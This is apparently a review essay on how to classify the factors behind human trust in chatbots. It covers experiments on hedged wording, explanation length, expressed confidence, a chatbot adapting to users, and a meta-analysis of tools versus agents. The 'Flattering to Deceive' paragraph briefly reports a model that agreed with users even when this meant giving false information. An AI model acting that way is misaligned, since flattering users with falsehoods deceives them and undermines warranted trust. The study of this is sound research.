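Some factors were hard to classify under the scheme even before chatbots. Cameron and colleagues point out that an operator's workload counts as a human factor, while task complexity and multitasking count as environmental ones, although experimenters use the latter two to increase workload. One solution is to classify each factor by what the researcher changed. An experiment that changes only a chatbot's wording would then concern a machine factor, but whether that factor belonged with performance or attributes would still be unclear.

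### Experiments that change only the wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical.

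| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in its answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Belief that it is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| How humanlike it seemed (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

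First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI, confidence and the intention to use the system, and they increased the number of correct final answers. Impersonal hedges made no significant difference to any of these. The 114 people who never saw the AI matched its answers 58.4% of the time, so seeing its unhedged answers raised agreement by 22.5 percentage points. First-person hedges reduced this increase by 6.1 points, or just over a quarter.

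Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The AI performed equally well in all three groups, yet people had less confidence in the hedged answers, as if the hedges were evidence about performance. Classifying the hedges as an attribute of the system doesn't fit the results well either, because first-person hedges did not make the system seem more humanlike.

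The results for individual answers suggest that people may read the two kinds of hedge differently. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged answers, a significant difference. In the first-person group, they agreed with 73.4% and 79.5%, and the difference was not significant. People may take "it's not clear" as a comment on the question and "I'm not sure" as a comment on the machine. That would explain why their intention to use the system was nearly half a standard deviation lower with first-person hedges than with impersonal ones. But the confidence ratings do not fit this explanation, since first-person hedges lowered confidence in the hedged answers slightly more than impersonal ones did (by 0.44 points against 0.30).

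The length of an answer can also change how much people believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had answered a question correctly. In the experiments on wording, 179 people saw answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. The shortest, typically nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Different people saw the same question in different styles, so the style was unrelated to the question's difficulty.

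Steyvers and colleagues found that people believed answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and answers with no explanation least. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that they rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would give 0.5.

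Expressed confidence also strongly affected belief, and Steyvers and colleagues used this to simulate a model that expresses uncertainty. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording roughly matched the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. People's ratings then tracked the model's accuracy better, although their own answers to the questions did not improve. "I'm not sure" was useful evidence about performance here, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment the same words gave no information about it. To classify such a sentence correctly, a meta-analyst would need to know whether the model's wording reflected its chance of being right, and many papers may not report this.

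Phrases that seem similar can affect reliance differently. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Chance could therefore explain part of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", but not the gap between either of them and "not sure". The effect of "not sure" was much smaller in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because those answers also included an explanation and links.

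*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested general warnings about the risks of using language models for health information. The warnings reduced trust on every part of the questionnaire, including general beliefs about the models, which hedges had left unchanged. Yet people who saw a warning were not significantly more or less confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the model than people who didn't. A single average for "communication" would combine warnings, hedges and long explanations, which affect different things and sometimes work in opposite directions.

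### When the words depend on the user

Researchers usually write or generate the chatbot's answers in advance. Kim and colleagues adapted answers they had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. The 604-person experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) also used pre-generated answers, because live answers vary from one person to the next. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the chatbot's words then no longer depend on what the user writes, which is one of the things that distinguish a conversation from an alarm.

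A chatbot's reply depends partly on the user's question, so a human factor, such as expertise, can change a machine factor, such as how technical the reply is. If two people ask a chatbot for help and only one trusts it, they may have received different replies. When two pilots hear the same alarm, by contrast, any difference in their trust must come from the pilots or their circumstances.

Cameron and colleagues give an early example from research on robots. When a robot adapted its dialogue to experts, using the names of tools without explaining them, the experts found it more effective and less patronising. An invented example shows what such adaptation would do to a ranking of antecedents. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users are experts, and that people rate their trust from 1 to 7:

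| | Plain reply | Technical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 | 3 |
| Experts | 4 | 6 |

If the chatbot chooses its style at random, experts trust it more than novices do, with average scores of 5 and 4. Plain and technical replies both score 4.5 on average across the two groups.

Now suppose that the chatbot always recognises experts and gives them technical replies, while novices get plain ones. Experts still trust it one point more than novices do (6 against 5), and the same difference now appears between people who receive technical replies and people who receive plain ones, because these are the same two groups. A meta-analyst could count this difference once as a human factor and once as a machine factor, and no analysis of these data could separate the effect of expertise from the effect of reply style.

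The problem remains when the chatbot adapts imperfectly. If it chooses the right style for 80% of novices and 80% of experts, average trust is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 for plain replies and 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 for technical ones. In a survey, technical replies would be associated with 0.6 points more trust. But a designer who made every reply technical would reduce novices' average trust from 4.6 to 3.

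In this example, trust depends most on whether the style suits the user. Average trust is 4.5 when the chatbot chooses a style at random and 5.5 when it always chooses the one that suits the user. This one-point gain comes from matching the style to the user, rather than from either one alone.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) randomly assigned 224 people to a language model that either kept its position or changed it to suit the user. The model's manner was also either complimentary or neutral. Changing position increased trust when the manner was neutral but reduced it when the manner was complimentary. Averaging across both manners could hide these opposite effects.

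Sun's experiment had about 56 people in each of its four groups. With groups that small, an interaction effect has to reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a significant result may exaggerate the true effect. The rule itself fits in the scheme under the robot's adaptability, but what each participant read still depended partly on their opinions.

*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people on a model that agreed with users even when this meant giving false information. People who used it trusted it in only 58% of their choices, and their trust ratings fell, while the comparison group's rose. The two experiments may be compatible if people like a chatbot that changes its position to match their opinion but distrust one that gives an answer they can see is wrong. The effect of agreement would then depend on what the user knows.

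### Tools and agents

Another way to sort the factors is by whether people treat an AI system as a tool or as an agent that makes decisions and interacts with them. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with 119,358 people. They classed transparency and reliability as tool traits, and they classed anthropomorphism and whether the AI gives advice or acts by itself as agent traits. They put four traits in both classes: capability, cost, the range of tasks the AI handles, and how closely it involves the user.

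Li and colleagues measured acceptance, meaning how favourably people responded to an AI system compared with a human doing the same task. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to the AI, by 0.15 standard deviations. Acceptance is not the same as trust. Someone may accept a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour without trusting it much, or trust a diagnostic program and still prefer a doctor. The measures overlap, however, because Li and colleagues counted beliefs about an AI's reliability as part of acceptance.

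The two views of AI lead to opposite predictions for three of the shared traits, which allows a rough test of the distinction. The last column gives the estimated change in acceptance, in standard deviations, after controlling for the other factors.

| Trait | If AI is a tool | If AI is an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles many kinds of task | higher acceptance | lower acceptance | 0.28 |
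| Costs money to use | lower acceptance | higher acceptance | 0.37 |
| Involves the user closely | lower acceptance | higher acceptance | 0.05, not significant |

The result for the range of tasks favours the tool view, the result for cost favours the agent view, and the result for the third trait favours neither. The cost estimate is unreliable, though, because only eight effects involved an AI that cost money, and Li and colleagues found that the result depended on a few observations. People may see an AI as a tool in some respects and an agent in others, but the test can't show this directly, because Li and colleagues assigned the traits to the two views on theoretical grounds and their list of coded variables doesn't include how participants saw the AI.

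A statement such as "I'm not sure, but I think the answer is B" is also hard to classify under either agent traits or tool traits. Li and colleagues count humanlike language as anthropomorphism, an agent trait, but the statement also concerns reliability, a tool trait.

Anthropomorphism was associated with lower acceptance (−0.38), although Yu found that it was associated with higher trust in AI. The results may conflict partly because acceptance and trust are different outcomes. The studies may also differ in the tasks they covered, since researchers might give AI human features mostly for tasks where people would rather deal with a human. Only 18 of the 287 effects involved humanlike AI, and the association was weaker and not significant (−0.15) before Li and colleagues controlled for other factors.

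Presenting a language model as a companion also changes people's beliefs about its mind, as the title of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* indicates. Whether a chatbot counts as a tool or an agent therefore depends partly on its user and its advertising, so recording the distinction only as a machine factor would be a mistake.

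### Separating the task from the context

Yu makes a smaller change to the three-part scheme by separating the task from the wider context. This draws on a formula from Schilke and colleagues, "A trusts B with respect to issue X". The pilot may trust the chatbot to correct spelling but not to interpret tax law, and this difference has nothing to do with the pilot's team or culture. The 2011 scheme put task, team and culture together under the environment.

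A separate group for task antecedents could include impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear", if people do read them as comments on the question. It would not help with adaptation, because a meta-analyst would still calculate separate averages for the user, the machine and the task. Proximity and similarity between person and AI would also remain hard to classify, because they describe the relationship between the person and the machine.

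A different set of categories can have the same problem. Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 102 articles by five challenges: transparency, accuracy, automation, anthropomorphism and the mass collection of data. The chatbot's reply could still go under any of three categories, transparency, accuracy or anthropomorphism.

### Keep the scheme, extend it or replace it

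The main argument for keeping the three-part scheme is that it is simple and works well for fixed machines. It also lets researchers compare new results with old ones, provided everyone classifies a factor by what the experimenter changed. Keeping it for chatbots would be reasonable if experiments that varied both users and wording found that the effect of wording on trust differed little between users.

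The invented example shows how to measure this. Its four trust scores have a variance of 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from expertise, none from the style of the reply and 1.00 from the combination of the two. Separate human and machine averages would therefore miss 80% of the variation. If the combination typically accounted for only 10% in real experiments, the scheme could ignore it and miss little of the variation.

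In experiments so far, first-person hedges reduce the intention to use a system, impersonal hedges don't, and long explanations increase belief in its answers. A category for communication would be more useful if different kinds of wording had similar effects on trust, distinct from those of performance or appearance, but these results give little reason to expect that. A narrower category for expressed confidence would make more sense, especially if researchers also recorded whether the confidence matched the system's accuracy. Citations need similar treatment because they can raise trust even when the sources give weak support, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

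A scheme based on the relationship would instead describe how well a system suits a particular user and task. Its antecedents could include whether an explanation suits the user's knowledge and whether the system shares the user's opinion. Cameron and colleagues also suggest studying reciprocal trust, in which a person trusts a partner more because the partner trusts them. A robot might produce this effect by asking for help when it meets an obstacle, but the 2011 scheme covers only the person's trust in the robot.

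A measure of how well the system suits the user should replace the scheme only if it predicts trust better than the user's and system's separate features do, and also works for people and tasks not used to develop it. Sun's experiment is the best support for this approach so far, but it is a single study of one kind of adaptation.

The relationship scheme would also need much more data. Five types of user and five styles of reply give 10 separate averages but 25 combinations, and testing each combination with 50 people would take 1,250 participants. Records of real conversations could supply larger samples, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that they mostly leave out what users privately believe and later decide, so researchers would also have to ask for trust ratings during the conversations.

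There is currently too little evidence to justify replacing the scheme, but enough to justify separating the task from the context, as Yu does, and reporting trust for each combination of user and wording. Researchers who vary a chatbot's wording and record participants' characteristics already have the data to do this. If they published those results, a later meta-analysis could test whether the combinations matter enough to justify a new scheme.
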